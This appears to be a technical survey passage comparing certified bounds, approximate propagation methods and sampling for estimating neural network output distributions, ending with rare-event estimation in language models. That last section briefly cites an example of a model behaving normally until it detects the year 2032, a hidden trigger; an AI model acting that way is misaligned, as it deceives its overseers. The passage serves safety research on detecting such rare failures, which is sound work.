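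Working with score differences solves this. Class 1 wins if fⱼ − f₁ is negative for every other class j, so apart from ties, the probability that it wins is the joint CDF of these differences at (0, …, 0). Szász and colleagues and Tsao and Talbot compute the differences in an extra affine layer, which we can merge with the last layer if that layer has no activation. Alternatively, we can subtract the highest rival score from class 1's score, as Jia and Rinard do. A few ReLUs can compute the maximum, so the network has a single output, and class 1 wins when it is positive.

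We should take the difference between scores before bounding the network. Suppose two scores are 5h and 4.9h, where h is the output of a tanh neuron that we know up to an error e. Their difference is 0.1h, with an error of at most 0.1e. If we bound the scores separately and then subtract, the error can reach 9.9e.

The class probabilities also constrain each other, because they add up to 1 if ties have zero probability. If the lower bounds for three classes are 0.70, 0.15 and 0.05, the first class can't have a probability above 0.80, even if its certified upper bound is higher.

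## How do certified bounds compare with approximate propagation?

Approximate methods return a single output distribution without a bound on its error. Most replace the true distribution with a simple one, such as a Gaussian, and update the few parameters that describe it. This can take little more computation than running the network. Accuracy depends on the network and the noise.

### Linearising at the mean

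The simplest method replaces the network with its tangent at the mean input μ:

f(x) ≈ f(μ) + J(x − μ).

The Jacobian J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. If the inputs have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the approximate output has mean f(μ) and covariance JΣJᵀ, and it is Gaussian if the inputs are. *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models* (Diamzon and Venturi, 2025) also derives the output density for independent uniform inputs. Each input then contributes an independent uniform term to the output, and a Fourier transform gives the density of the sum.

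Their networks use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. Such a network is piecewise affine, so the tangent is exact on the whole activation region around μ. The approximate CDF therefore differs from F by at most the probability that the input leaves this region. For Gaussian inputs, this probability is at most

Σᵢ Φ(−|zᵢ|/sᵢ),

where Φ is the standard normal CDF, zᵢ is the pre-activation of hidden neuron i at μ, and sᵢ is its standard deviation if all other neurons keep their state. For small noise, this turns the linearisation into a certified band. With 100 neurons that are all four standard deviations away from switching, the error is at most 0.003. But a single neuron only one standard deviation away adds 0.16 to the limit, so it soon becomes useless as the noise grows.

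Linearisation can fail badly on the distance network |x1 − x2|. If both inputs have the same mean, both pre-activations are zero at the mean. ReLU has no derivative at zero, but the two neurons' contributions to J cancel whether we use 0 or 1 for both. The linearised network therefore always outputs zero. With independent standard normal inputs, the true output averages 1.13 and is nonzero with probability 1.

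Diamzon and Venturi had much better results with networks that approximate a nonlinear operation on functions, using 31 inputs, 31 outputs and up to 20 layers of 64 neurons. They added uniform noise between −β and β to every input and compared the formulas' predictions with 100,000 samples. At β = 1 and above, some of the sampled densities were less symmetric and had heavier tails than predicted. Even at β = 1.5, the predicted correlations between outputs were close to the sampled ones, for example −0.82 and −0.77. The errors seemed to shrink with depth, which they attribute to how errors pass through the layers. The task may also have helped, since the slope of a network that approximates a smooth operation changes only gradually. They also tested networks that approximate a linear operation, for which a tangent at any point should work well.

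*Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (Adams and Venturi, 2026) extends the method to random weights and to networks that repeatedly take their own prediction as the next input. In their experiments, the variance of a single Gaussian grew rapidly over these steps until the predictions became unstable. Adams and Venturi therefore use many points, each with its own small Gaussian. Every few steps, they draw a new point from each Gaussian and restart the Gaussian there with zero variance.

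Restarting too rarely brings the instability back, but restarting too often understates the uncertainty, partly because each restart discards the correlation between the prediction and the weights. For example, if every step adds the same unknown constant with variance v, the true variance after 100 steps is 10,000v. Restarting every ten steps gives an estimate of 1,000v, and restarting after every step gives 100v.

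### Matching the mean and variance

Linearisation does not account for the increase in the mean when ReLU cuts off negative values. Moment matching calculates the mean and variance after each activation and passes a Gaussian with that mean and variance to the next layer. Krapf and colleagues describe a version by Gast and Roth (2018) for ReLU and leaky ReLU networks.

Let the pre-activation Z be Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let a = μ/σ, and let p(a) = e^(−a²/2)/√(2π) be the standard normal density. If we write Z = μ + σT with T standard normal, ReLU keeps the values with T > −a. Integrating over these gives

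- mean of ReLU(Z) = μΦ(a) + σp(a)
- mean of ReLU(Z)² = (μ² + σ²)Φ(a) + μσp(a)

The variance is the second line minus the square of the first. These formulas are exact, and the error comes from treating ReLU(Z) as Gaussian afterwards.

For a standard Gaussian, μ = 0 and σ = 1. Half of the inputs are negative, so the output has an atom of 1/2 at zero. The formulas give the mean as 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and the variance as 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. The table compares the true output with both approximations, using slope 1 for the linearisation at zero:

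| | True output | Moment matching | Linearisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0 |
| Variance | 0.341 | 0.341 | 1 |
| Probability of a negative output | 0 | 0.247 | 0.5 |
| F(0) | 0.5 | 0.247 | 0.5 |
| F(1) | 0.841 | 0.848 | 0.841 |

Moment matching gets the mean and variance exactly right, but it halves the probability that the output is at most zero and gives a probability of almost 25 percent to negative outputs, which a ReLU can't produce. Other continuous distributions would hardly do better, because the true CDF jumps from 0 to 1/2 at zero, and a continuous CDF must be off by at least 1/4 on one side of the jump. The curves of a certified band can jump too, so they don't have this limitation.

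The error may matter less inside a wide network, where the next layer sums many outputs. If these are only weakly dependent, their sum is often close to Gaussian even though each term has an atom. This argument doesn't apply to a ReLU at the output or to a sum that a few neurons dominate.

### Stable distributions

Petersen and colleagues defend linearisation with a theorem about a single ReLU. For a Gaussian input with mean μ and standard deviation σ, linearisation gives the Gaussian closest to the true output in total variation distance, counting a point mass as a limiting case. If μ is at least zero, linearisation keeps the input Gaussian unchanged, which matches the true output above zero. If μ is negative, it puts all the probability at zero, where the true output has more than half of its probability. The distance is Φ(−|μ|/σ) in both cases.

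In the example above, linearisation has a smaller total variation distance than moment matching (0.50 against 0.54), but moment matching has a smaller Wasserstein distance (0.25 against 0.40), which measures how far probability has to move. Petersen and colleagues found the same exception in their comparison, where linearisation had the smaller Wasserstein distance except when μ was very close to zero.

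The method is called stable distribution propagation because it uses distributions that keep their form when we add independent variables or rescale them. For Gaussians, it is equivalent to linearising the whole network at the mean, since the Jacobians of the layers multiply to J. It also covers Cauchy distributions, whose tails are so heavy that they have no mean or variance to match. If the inputs are independent Cauchy variables, the method computes the scale of an output as the sum of the input scales, each multiplied by the absolute value of the output's derivative with respect to that input.

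### Dependence between neurons

Cheap versions of these methods store only a variance for each neuron and treat the neurons as independent. Petersen and colleagues measured the effect on networks with four ReLU layers trained on the Iris data. The table shows how much of the predicted distribution overlaps with one estimated from a million samples, where 1 means that they coincide:

| Noise (standard deviation) | Linearisation, with covariances | Moment matching, with approximate covariances | Gaussian fitted to 100 samples | Linearisation, variances only | Moment matching, variances only |
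|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Keeping the covariances mattered far more than the choice between linearisation and moment matching. In the distance network, for example, each of the two neurons has an output variance of 0.68 when the inputs are standard normal. Adding these as if the neurons were independent gives 1.36, but the true variance of the sum is 0.73, because one neuron is always zero when the other is positive.

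To get this right, we need the covariance of two ReLU outputs. If Z1 and Z2 are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, standard deviations σ1 and σ2, and correlation ρ, then

mean of ReLU(Z1)·ReLU(Z2) = σ1σ2/(2π) · [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)].

In the distance network, ρ is −1 and this mean is zero, which gives the correct variance. *An analytic solution to covariance propagation in neural networks* (Wright, Nakahira and Moura, 2024) builds a propagation method on analytic covariances. Such calculations can be slow, since a layer of n neurons has an n × n covariance matrix. Petersen and colleagues estimate that, for one of their digit classifiers, one pass of approximate moment matching with covariances would take as long as 12,500 ordinary passes.

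Characteristic functions avoid the Gaussian assumption. The characteristic function of Z gives the average of e^(itZ) for every real number t, and it determines the whole distribution, including atoms. The characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of their characteristic functions. Pilipovsky and colleagues (2023) use this to compute the output distribution, but Wang and Tsiotras point out that this method assumes the neurons in every layer are independent and is impractical for deep and wide networks. Even the two neurons of the distance network are not independent.

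Gaussian mixtures can also describe more complicated distributions. According to Krapf and colleagues, Zhang and Shin (2021) approximate the input with a mixture and pass each component through an activation layer separately. They estimate each component's new mean and variance from a few systematically chosen points, a technique called the unscented transform. Narrow components help because most of them lie almost entirely on one side of zero. ReLU leaves those above zero nearly unchanged and turns those below into nearly a point mass at zero. However, ten components for each of six independent inputs already make a million combinations. These mixtures also have no error bound, unlike those with a proved Wasserstein bound.

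### The piecewise linear transformation

Krapf and colleagues approximate the input density instead of the network. Their piecewise linear transformation (PLT) uses the activation regions of a ReLU network, as the exact computation of the output CDF does, but with a simpler density:

1. Split every activation region into simplices, and keep dividing these until all edges are shorter than a chosen length.
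2. Replace the density on each simplex with a constant, the average of its values at the vertices.
3. Multiply this constant by the simplex's volume to get its probability.
4. Run the network on the centre of the simplex, and add the probability to the output bin that contains the result.

The bins form a histogram of the output. A second version calculates the density at a chosen output by measuring the part of each simplex that the network maps to that output. Both versions preserve the dependence between neurons because every simplex passes through the whole network at once.

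Take the one-neuron network ReLU(2x − 1), with x uniform between 0 and 1. We divide the input range into ten equal intervals, each with probability 0.1. The network maps the five intervals below 1/2 to zero and the centres of the others to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With output bins of width 0.25, the accumulated probabilities are:

| y | True F(y) | PLT | Bounds from whole intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
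| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.9 | 0.8 to 0.9 |

PLT is too low twice and too high once because it assigns all of an interval's probability to one bin, even when the interval's outputs fall into two. In the last column, such intervals count as undecided, which gives certified bounds from the same ten intervals.

Krapf and colleagues compared PLT with three faster methods on 13 datasets, each with two different shares of uncertain values. For the reference distribution, they kept doubling the number of random samples until the result hardly changed. PLT was closest to it in all 26 settings and by all three distance measures they used. The table shows some of the L1 distances, meaning the total difference between two densities:

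| Dataset, share uncertain | PLT | Moment matching | Active subspace | Unscented transform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, 25% | 0.014 | 0.534 | 0.259 | 0.420 |
| Iris, 25% | 0.023 | 1.854 | 0.564 | 0.999 |
| California, 50% | 0.304 | 0.836 | 0.415 | 0.750 |
| Breast, 50% | 0.230 | 1.632 | 0.281 | 22.927 |

The active subspace method looks for the few input directions that affect the output most, fits a simpler function of those directions, and draws samples from that function.

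The last value in the table can't be a true L1 distance, because the L1 distance between two probability densities is at most 2. A likely cause is a very narrow Gaussian evaluated on too coarse a grid. PLT's lead doesn't depend on this value, since PLT is also ahead where all the distances are plausible.

### Is the grid fine enough?

Kofnov and colleagues object that we can't tell whether PLT's grid is fine enough without knowing the true output distribution. Krapf and colleagues prove that the error disappears as the simplices and bins shrink, but any computation uses a finite grid. Refining the grid until the histogram stops changing is sensible, but it doesn't prove the grid is fine enough, because two coarse grids can miss the same narrow peak. Kofnov and colleagues also criticise the experiments for comparing histograms instead of the actual densities.

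The objection applies to PLT as published, but we can bound both of its errors without knowing the output distribution. Krapf and colleagues prove that the network never increases the error from approximating the input density. If the exact and approximate densities differ by a total of at most 0.01, this error changes no output probability by more than 0.01. We can bound that difference from the largest and smallest values of the density on each simplex. The second error comes from the bins. The network is affine on each simplex, so its values at the vertices give the exact output range, and the simplices whose range contains y limit the error at y. With these two bounds, PLT would produce a certified band for ReLU networks, much like that of Kofnov and colleagues.

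PLT also estimates the output density. A band around F, even a very narrow one, limits only the average density over an interval, so the density at a single point can be arbitrarily high. Someone who wants to see whether the output has two peaks may therefore prefer PLT's histogram, as long as small errors don't matter.

### Speed, large networks and training

Approximate propagation is useful mainly because it is fast. Petersen and colleagues timed one pass through the CIFAR-10 training photographs on a single graphics card:

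| Network | Ordinary training | Moment matching, variances only | Linearisation, variances only | Linearisation, with covariances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-layer convolutional network | 6.3 s | 6.3 s | 6.3 s | 20.8 s |
| ResNet-18 | 9.9 s | 30.7 s | 28.5 s | 251 s |

Even the slowest version took only about 25 times as long as ordinary training. It also remained accurate on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers. On 500 images with added Gaussian noise, the average total variation distance between the predicted class probabilities and those from 5,000 samples per image was 0.0007 for noise with standard deviation 0.01 and 0.037 for standard deviation 0.1. Exact integration over activation regions is infeasible here because each image has 3,072 input values.

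Linearisation works on already trained networks because the mean it computes is the network's ordinary prediction. Moment matching shifts the mean at every ReLU, and Petersen and colleagues report that this leads to poor predictions unless the network was trained with moment matching.

Analytic formulas also have derivatives with respect to the weights, so training can take uncertainty into account. Shekhovtosv, Flach and Busta (2018), in *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks*, already list this as an advantage of their method. For a classifier with Gaussian scores, Petersen and colleagues use the probability that the correct class beats a rival:

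P(S1 > S2) = Φ((μ1 − μ2)/√(σ1² + σ2² − 2σ12)),

where μ1 and μ2 are the mean scores, σ1² and σ2² their variances, and σ12 their covariance. Training raises this probability, averaged over all rivals, so it rewards weights that keep the correct class ahead under noise.

They tested this on a classifier for handwritten digits that could decline to answer. Half of the test images showed letters instead of digits. The score is the error rate averaged over all possible shares of answered images, and a perfect system would score 12.5 percent. An ordinary network with Cauchy propagation added after training scored 19.2 percent, and training with Gaussian propagation lowered the score to 18.3 percent.

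Another experiment tested intervals meant to contain 95 percent of the true values on eight regression datasets. Combining linearisation with a network that also predicts the noise in its output gave the narrowest intervals on five of the datasets, and these contained 94 or 95 percent of the test values on average. A certified band around F matters less for this use, because how often the intervals contain the true value can be measured directly on test data.

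## How do certified bounds compare with sampling?

Monte Carlo sampling estimates the output CDF F from n random inputs. The estimate is the empirical CDF Fₙ(y), the share of sampled outputs that are at most y. For any small α we choose, we can bound the estimate's error with probability at least 1 − α.

### A band around the whole curve

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits the error at all thresholds at once:

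P(Fₙ(y) and F(y) differ by more than ε for some y) ≤ 2·e^(−2nε²).

Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz published it in 1956 with an unspecified constant in front of the exponential. Massart proved in 1990 that the constant can be 2. If we set the right-hand side equal to α and solve for ε, we get

ε = √(ln(2/α) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − α, F therefore lies between Fₙ(y) − ε and Fₙ(y) + ε for every y. Some values of ε:

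| Samples | α = 5 percent | α = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.103 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.033 |
| 1 million | 0.0014 | 0.0033 |
| 100 million | 0.00014 | 0.00033 |

Making the confidence band ten times narrower takes 100 times as many samples. Reducing the probability that the band is wrong from 5 percent to one in a billion takes only 5.8 times as many.

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs, because the outputs are independent draws from a single distribution on the number line and the inequality holds for every such distribution. If F is continuous, F(f(X)) is uniform between 0 and 1, so the largest error has the same distribution for all networks. Atoms can only make this error smaller. A larger network does make each run slower.

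Sampling also avoids some of the corrections that a certified band needs. We can run the deployed program itself, so the result includes the program's rounding errors. We don't have to restrict Gaussian inputs to a box. If we have independent recordings of real inputs, we can use them directly without knowing the input density φ.

However, we have to fix the number of samples n in advance. If we keep adding samples until the band looks favourable, its failure probability is no longer α, whereas certified bounds are valid whenever the program stops. The chance of at least one failure also grows with the number of bands. If 73 independent bands each fail with a probability of 5 percent, at least one fails with a probability of about 98 percent.

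### An interval for one probability

For a single threshold, the Clopper–Pearson interval is usually narrower than the DKW band. Suppose k of n outputs exceed the threshold, and let p be the true probability of exceeding it. The interval has these ends:

- The lower end is the value of p at which k or more exceedances would have probability α/2. If k is 0, the lower end is 0.
- The upper end is the value of p at which k or fewer exceedances would have probability α/2. If k is n, the upper end is 1.

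The interval misses the true p with probability at most α for every sample size n, because the calculation uses the exact binomial distribution rather than a Gaussian approximation.

With uniform inputs, the output of the distance network |x1 − x2| exceeds 0.9 with probability 0.01. If 10 of 1,000 samples exceed 0.9, the 95 percent Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.0048 to 0.0183. The DKW band only shows that the probability is at most 0.053.

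We can also cover several thresholds by dividing α among Clopper–Pearson intervals, one per threshold. With 100 thresholds and a total failure probability of 1 percent, the intervals extend about 1.95/√n to each side where F is 0.5, and about 0.39/√n where F is 0.99. The DKW band extends 1.63/√n to each side everywhere, so it is narrower than these intervals in the middle of the distribution and wider in the tails.

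### The SaVer toolbox

*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) uses the DKW inequality to check whether a network's output lies in a given set with a required probability. It reduces the output to its signed distance from the set's boundary, which is negative inside the set and positive outside. The probability that the output lies in the set is the CDF of this distance at zero. If that probability is too low, *SAVER* searches for the smallest distance by which the set must grow to meet the requirement.

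The toolbox also has a second method, scenario optimisation, which enlarges the set until it contains every sampled output. This needs fewer samples because it doesn't estimate the rest of the CDF. The paper applies both methods to three examples, each time with a failure probability of 0.001:

| Example | Required probability | DKW error ε | DKW samples | Scenario samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
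| ReLU network with Cauchy inputs | 0.999 | 0.001 | 3,800,452 | 12,510 |
| Digit classifier with noisy pixels | 0.99 | 0.01 | 38,005 | 1,251 |
| Taxiing aircraft | 0.9 | 0.1 | 381 | 126 |

In the first example, the set is a disc of radius 20,000, chosen to be very large because Cauchy inputs have heavy tails. The radius could be reduced to about 770 with DKW and about 16,200 with scenario optimisation. The DKW radius is smaller because it is based on the 99.9 percent quantile of the samples, while scenario optimisation has to include the most extreme sample.

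The DKW version guarantees less than the required probability. It picks the distance at which the empirical CDF reaches that probability, but the true CDF may be lower by ε. The smaller disc is therefore guaranteed to contain the output with probability 0.998 rather than 0.999, and for the aircraft the guaranteed probability is 0.8 rather than 0.9.

The aircraft example shows that sampling can test a whole control system, which the certified methods can't easily do. A network estimates the plane's position from noisy camera images, and a controller steers by these estimates. The plane starts 5 metres from the centre line and should be within 1 metre of it after taxiing for 100 metres. The 381 simulator runs took two hours and showed that the plane doesn't do this reliably enough. Relaxing the 1-metre limit by 0.9 metres would satisfy the DKW version, and relaxing it by 1.25 metres would satisfy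 the scenario version. A certified band would need bounds on the simulator and the controller as well as the network, for noise in every pixel of every image.

The sample numbers for scenario optimisation come from a general formula that gives more samples than this simple case needs. If the probability of exceeding some distance is more than 0.1, the probability that n samples all stay below that distance is less than 0.9ⁿ. This is below 0.001 for n = 66, so 66 runs would have been enough instead of 126.

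The classifier failed its test, but this result is doubtful. The paper's condition for "the score of the digit 7 is the highest" has the wrong sign, so it requires that score to be the lowest. If the program has the same error, the test did not measure the classifier's robustness.

### The published comparison

Kofnov and colleagues compared their certified bands with sampling and with the piecewise linear transformation (PLT) of Krapf and colleagues, which approximates the output distribution with a histogram. For Diabetes, they used a ReLU network with layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons and added Gaussian noise to one input. For Iris and Wine, a dataset of chemical measurements, they reused Krapf and colleagues' networks and test cases. Each of these cases has one to three missing inputs, modeled by a Gaussian mixture fitted to 50 imputed values.

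For each case, they drew 100 million samples and counted the grid points at which the sampling estimate or PLT fell outside the certified band. The grid has 20 points for Diabetes and 8,000 for the other datasets. The figures below come from the February 2025 preprint, except for the last column, which applies the DKW formula to the mean width of the bands:

| Dataset, share uncertain | Random inputs | Cases | Mean width (standard deviation) | Sampling outside: mean (median) | PLT outside: mean (median) | Samples for the same width at 95% |
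|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1 | 73 | 0.01337 (0.005) | 7 (7) | 18 (19) | 41,000 |
| Iris, 25% | 1 | 25 | 0.00988 (0.016) | 1,093 (1,080) | 1,604 (2,148) | 76,000 |
| Iris, 25% | 2 | 10 | 0.01236 (0.021) | 793 (697) | 1,528 (2,162) | 48,000 |
| Iris, 25% | 3 | — | — | — | — | — |
| Iris, 50% | 1 | 20 | 0.05534 (0.077) | 305 (30) | 500 (4) | 2,400 |
| Iris, 50% | 2 | 23 | 0.04709 (0.090) | 980 (1,016) | 1,312 (2,031) | 3,300 |
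| Iris, 50% | 3 | 8 | 0.06864 (0.108) | 779 (599) | 1,150 (1,000) | 1,600 |
| Wine, 25% | 1 | 32 | 0.02014 (0.055) | 1,066 (1,242) | 1,708 (2,172) | 18,000 |
| Wine, 25% | 2 | 8 | 0.00909 (0.017) | 1,188 (1,347) | 1,839 (2,275) | 89,000 |
| Wine, 25% | 3 | 2 | 0.00008 (0.000) | 1,324 (1,324) | 2,516 (2,516) | 1.2 billion |
| Wine, 50% | 1 | 27 | 0.07590 (0.109) | 757 (273) | 1,027 (45) | 1,300 |
| Wine, 50% | 2 | 21 | 0.04214 (0.079) | 1,031 (1,193) | 1,304 (2,057) | 4,200 |
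| Wine, 50% | 3 | 13 | 0.06612 (0.102) | 550 (128) | 797 (40) | 1,700 |

On Diabetes, sampling fell outside the band at 7 of 20 points, and PLT fell outside at 18. On the other datasets, sampling fell outside at 4 to 17 percent of the points, and PLT at 6 to 31 percent.

The DKW formula suggests that 100 million samples are more accurate than the certified bands for most of the output range, although the counts above seem to suggest the opposite. With that many samples, the 95 percent band is 0.00027 wide. Only one row of the table has a smaller mean width, and it covers 2 of the 262 cases. On Diabetes, the sampling band is about 50 times narrower than the average certified band.

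Kofnov and colleagues cite this table when they write that sampling can need a massive number of runs to reach similar accuracy, which is true for the narrowest bands. In each of the other rows, between 1,300 and 89,000 samples are enough to match the certified band's average width. Even with a failure probability of one in a billion, matching the Diabetes width takes only about 240,000 samples, which a network of that size can process very quickly.

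The table also understates what a certified calculation can achieve. In 177 of the 262 cases, only one input is random. A ReLU network is then piecewise linear along a line, and the inputs with f(x) ≤ y form a few intervals. If G is the CDF of the input and the intervals run from aᵢ to bᵢ, then

F(y) = Σᵢ [G(bᵢ) − G(aᵢ)].

For a Gaussian mixture, G is a weighted sum of normal CDFs, which standard software computes to many digits, so the bands for these cases could be almost exact. They are wide only because the general method replaces the input density with simple bounds on each piece.

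### How samples fall outside a valid band

In all Iris and Wine rows except the narrowest, the band's width has a standard deviation larger than its mean. Kofnov and colleagues explain that where F is flat and the band is very tight, even a tiny sampling error puts the estimate outside the band.

For example, suppose F is about 10⁻⁹ over a long stretch of small outputs, and the band there runs from 0.9 · 10⁻⁹ to 1.1 · 10⁻⁹. With 100 million samples, the empirical CDF is always a multiple of 10⁻⁸, so it can't lie inside the band, and it will probably be 0. The error is far too small to matter for most purposes, but every grid point on this stretch counts as a miss.

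Neighbouring grid points also share most of their samples. If no sampled output falls between them, the estimate is the same at both, so a single random error can produce hundreds of misses. This may be one reason the mean and median differ so much in some rows. For Iris with one random input and half of the values uncertain, for example, the mean is 305 and the median is 30.

The counts don't show how far outside the band the estimates were, which would be more informative. If any estimate was more than 0.00033 outside, chance could hardly explain it, and there would have to be an error in one of the calculations or a mismatch between the two input distributions. Cutting off a Gaussian at three standard deviations, for instance, removes 0.0027 of the probability, about 20 times the 95 percent sampling error.

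PLT doesn't use random samples, so its misses have a different cause. Kofnov and colleagues attribute them to numerical inaccuracy and to grids that are too coarse where the density changes quickly. A finer grid can reduce these errors.

### Failures too rare to sample

If a failure has probability p, n samples contain no failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So after n samples without a failure, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence that p is at most about 3/n. (The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval gives 3.7/n, because it reserves half of the 5 percent error probability for its lower end.) With 100 million samples and no failures, this bound is 3 · 10⁻⁸, whereas the DKW inequality gives 1.4 · 10⁻⁴.

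A certified method can bound a small probability far more efficiently than sampling if the network has few inputs. For example, the distance network's output exceeds 0.999 with a probability of one in a million. Branch and bound proves that this probability is below eight in a million after checking 68 cells. Sampling needs about 375,000 runs with no output above 0.999 to support the same limit with 95 percent confidence.

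To estimate the failure probability p itself, sampling must produce enough failures. With n runs, the relative standard error is about 1/√(np), so an error of 10 percent takes around 100 failures. For p = 10⁻⁶, that means about 100 million runs.

Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing inputs from a density ψ under which failures are common, and weighting each failure by φ(x)/ψ(x) to correct for the change. In the distance network, we can draw uniformly from the two corner squares of side 0.001 at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their total area is 2 · 10⁻⁶, and half of the points in them give an output above 0.999. With 1,000 samples, we get the correct value of 10⁻⁶ with a standard error of about 3 percent.

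This works because we know where the failures are. If ψ misses a region of failures, the estimate will be too low, and we won't be able to tell from the samples.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting finds its way to the failures in stages. It uses a score s(x) that grows as an input gets closer to failure, and a series of levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, where reaching L_K counts as a failure. The failure probability is then a product of larger probabilities:

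P(s(X) ≥ L_K) = P(s(X) ≥ L₁) · P(s(X) ≥ L₂ | s(X) ≥ L₁) · … · P(s(X) ≥ L_K | s(X) ≥ L_(K−1)).

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe the adaptive version, which chooses the levels as it runs:

1. Draw N random inputs and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level so that a chosen share of the inputs reaches it, and record this share.
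3. Discard the inputs below the level and replace them with copies of the others.
4. Move the copies by small random steps that never take them below the level, so that they spread out again.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches the failure threshold, then multiply the recorded shares.

For the distance network, the score can be the output itself. If one input in ten passes each level, the levels are about 0.684, 0.9, 0.968, 0.99, 0.997 and 0.999, and the product of the six fractions is 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. With N = 1,000 inputs at each level and ideal random steps, the relative standard error is about 23 percent. Plain sampling would need more than 18 million runs for the same accuracy, while splitting needs 6,000 plus the runs for the random steps.

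Webb and colleagues applied this method to image classifiers in 2019. Parulekar and Liu cite a proof that the idealised version is unbiased, so its estimates are correct on average over many runs. A single estimate can still be badly wrong, because the method finds only the failures it can reach by moving towards inputs with higher scores.

Suppose we change the distance network so that it also outputs 1 on a square of side 0.001 near the middle of the diagonal. The true failure probability doubles to two in a million. The ordinary scores around this square are close to zero, so unless one of the first inputs lands in it, splitting discards the whole area at the first level and still returns about one in a million. A verifier's bounds account for the square because they must cover the entire input space.

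### Rare outputs of language models

Current methods are far from being able to certify bounds on such small probabilities for large networks, so researchers have developed better ways to estimate them. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) explains that rare failures matter because they can become much more common when the inputs change. For example, a model might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

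Wu and Hilton, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), studied small transformers with one to four layers. Such a model reads a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), scores every possible next token, and picks the one with the highest score. Wu and Hilton estimated the probability that the model picks a particular token when the input sequence is random. This is the probability that a single output, the token's score minus the highest score among the other tokens, is positive. But the inputs are discrete, so they have no density φ.

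They tested two approaches:

- Importance sampling searches for input sequences that lead to the target token. Parulekar and Liu report that for the rarest tokens it often finds none and returns zero.
- Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) works with the model's last internal activations. It splits each activation vector into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. This turns n samples into n² combinations, but it assumes that the two parts are independent.

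For two of the models, the average loss over eight kinds of input was 2.2 to 3.3 for importance sampling, 3.8 to 4.9 for QLD, and 6.5 to 6.9 for always guessing the same value. These losses look like squared errors in the natural logarithm of the probability. If so, importance sampling was typically off by a factor of four to six, and QLD by a factor of seven to nine. The results include a correction that Wu and Hilton fitted using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. The correction can turn an estimate of zero into a positive one.

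The ranking of the methods depends on how we score their errors. One of the losses Wu and Hilton use is q/p − ln(q/p) − 1, where q is the true probability and p is the estimate. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Parulekar and Liu propose a related family of losses that stay finite at zero and let the user choose how much worse an underestimate is. If underestimates are unacceptable, a certified upper bound is ideal, provided one is available and not too loose.

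Parulekar and Liu also apply multilevel splitting to the model's internal activations. Activations vary continuously, so small random steps are easier to make in them than in text. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, this method did better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate. The splitting method draws its steps from a distribution fitted to the activations, so the accuracy of its estimates depends on how good that fit is.

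Other recent work studies randomness in the generated text rather than in the input. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) fixes the prompt and estimates how often the model's random continuation contains a rare event. The ideal score for a partial text would be the probability that the event will still occur, but before the first token this is the probability we want to estimate. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead use signals from inside the model. They always sample from the original model, but regularly shift effort towards partial texts that seem more likely to lead to the event. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling gives on safety-related tasks, including some with modern large models.

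The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to replace sampling with deductions from a network's structure. *ARC progress update* gives the example of a failure that occurs only if three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. We can estimate each probability from roughly a million samples and multiply the estimates to get 10⁻¹⁸, which is too small to estimate by plain sampling. If we didn't know the conditions were independent, the three probabilities would only prove that the failure probability is between 0 and 10⁻⁶.

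*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports progress on a simpler problem, estimating the average output of a feedforward network with random weights under Gaussian inputs. ARC's method passes an approximate distribution through the layers without running the network on any input. For wide networks, it is more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation, but its estimates are not certified bounds. It is still unknown whether such methods can match sampling for very deep networks, or for narrow networks when the required error is very small. Extending them to trained networks is a further challenge.

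### When to use which

The number of random inputs matters most. Suppose we divide the input box into n equal cells and bound the output on each. With d inputs, the sides of the cells shrink as n^(−1/d), and so does the width of the certified band if the output density is bounded. The width of a sampling band shrinks as n^(−1/2). For the distance network, which has two inputs, the two methods are about equally good:

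| Cells or samples | Largest certified width at the grid points | Width of the 95 percent DKW band |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 1 million | 0.002 | 0.0027 |

Making the band ten times narrower by sampling takes 100 times as many samples, whatever the number of inputs. With certified bounds, it takes 10 times as many cells for one input, 100 times for two, and 100,000 times for five. If we need the bounds at only one threshold and split only the undecided cells, the number of cells grows more slowly, and the two methods improve at the same rate with three inputs. Exact integration for a ReLU network leaves no gap between the bounds, but the computation it requires depends on the number of activation regions.

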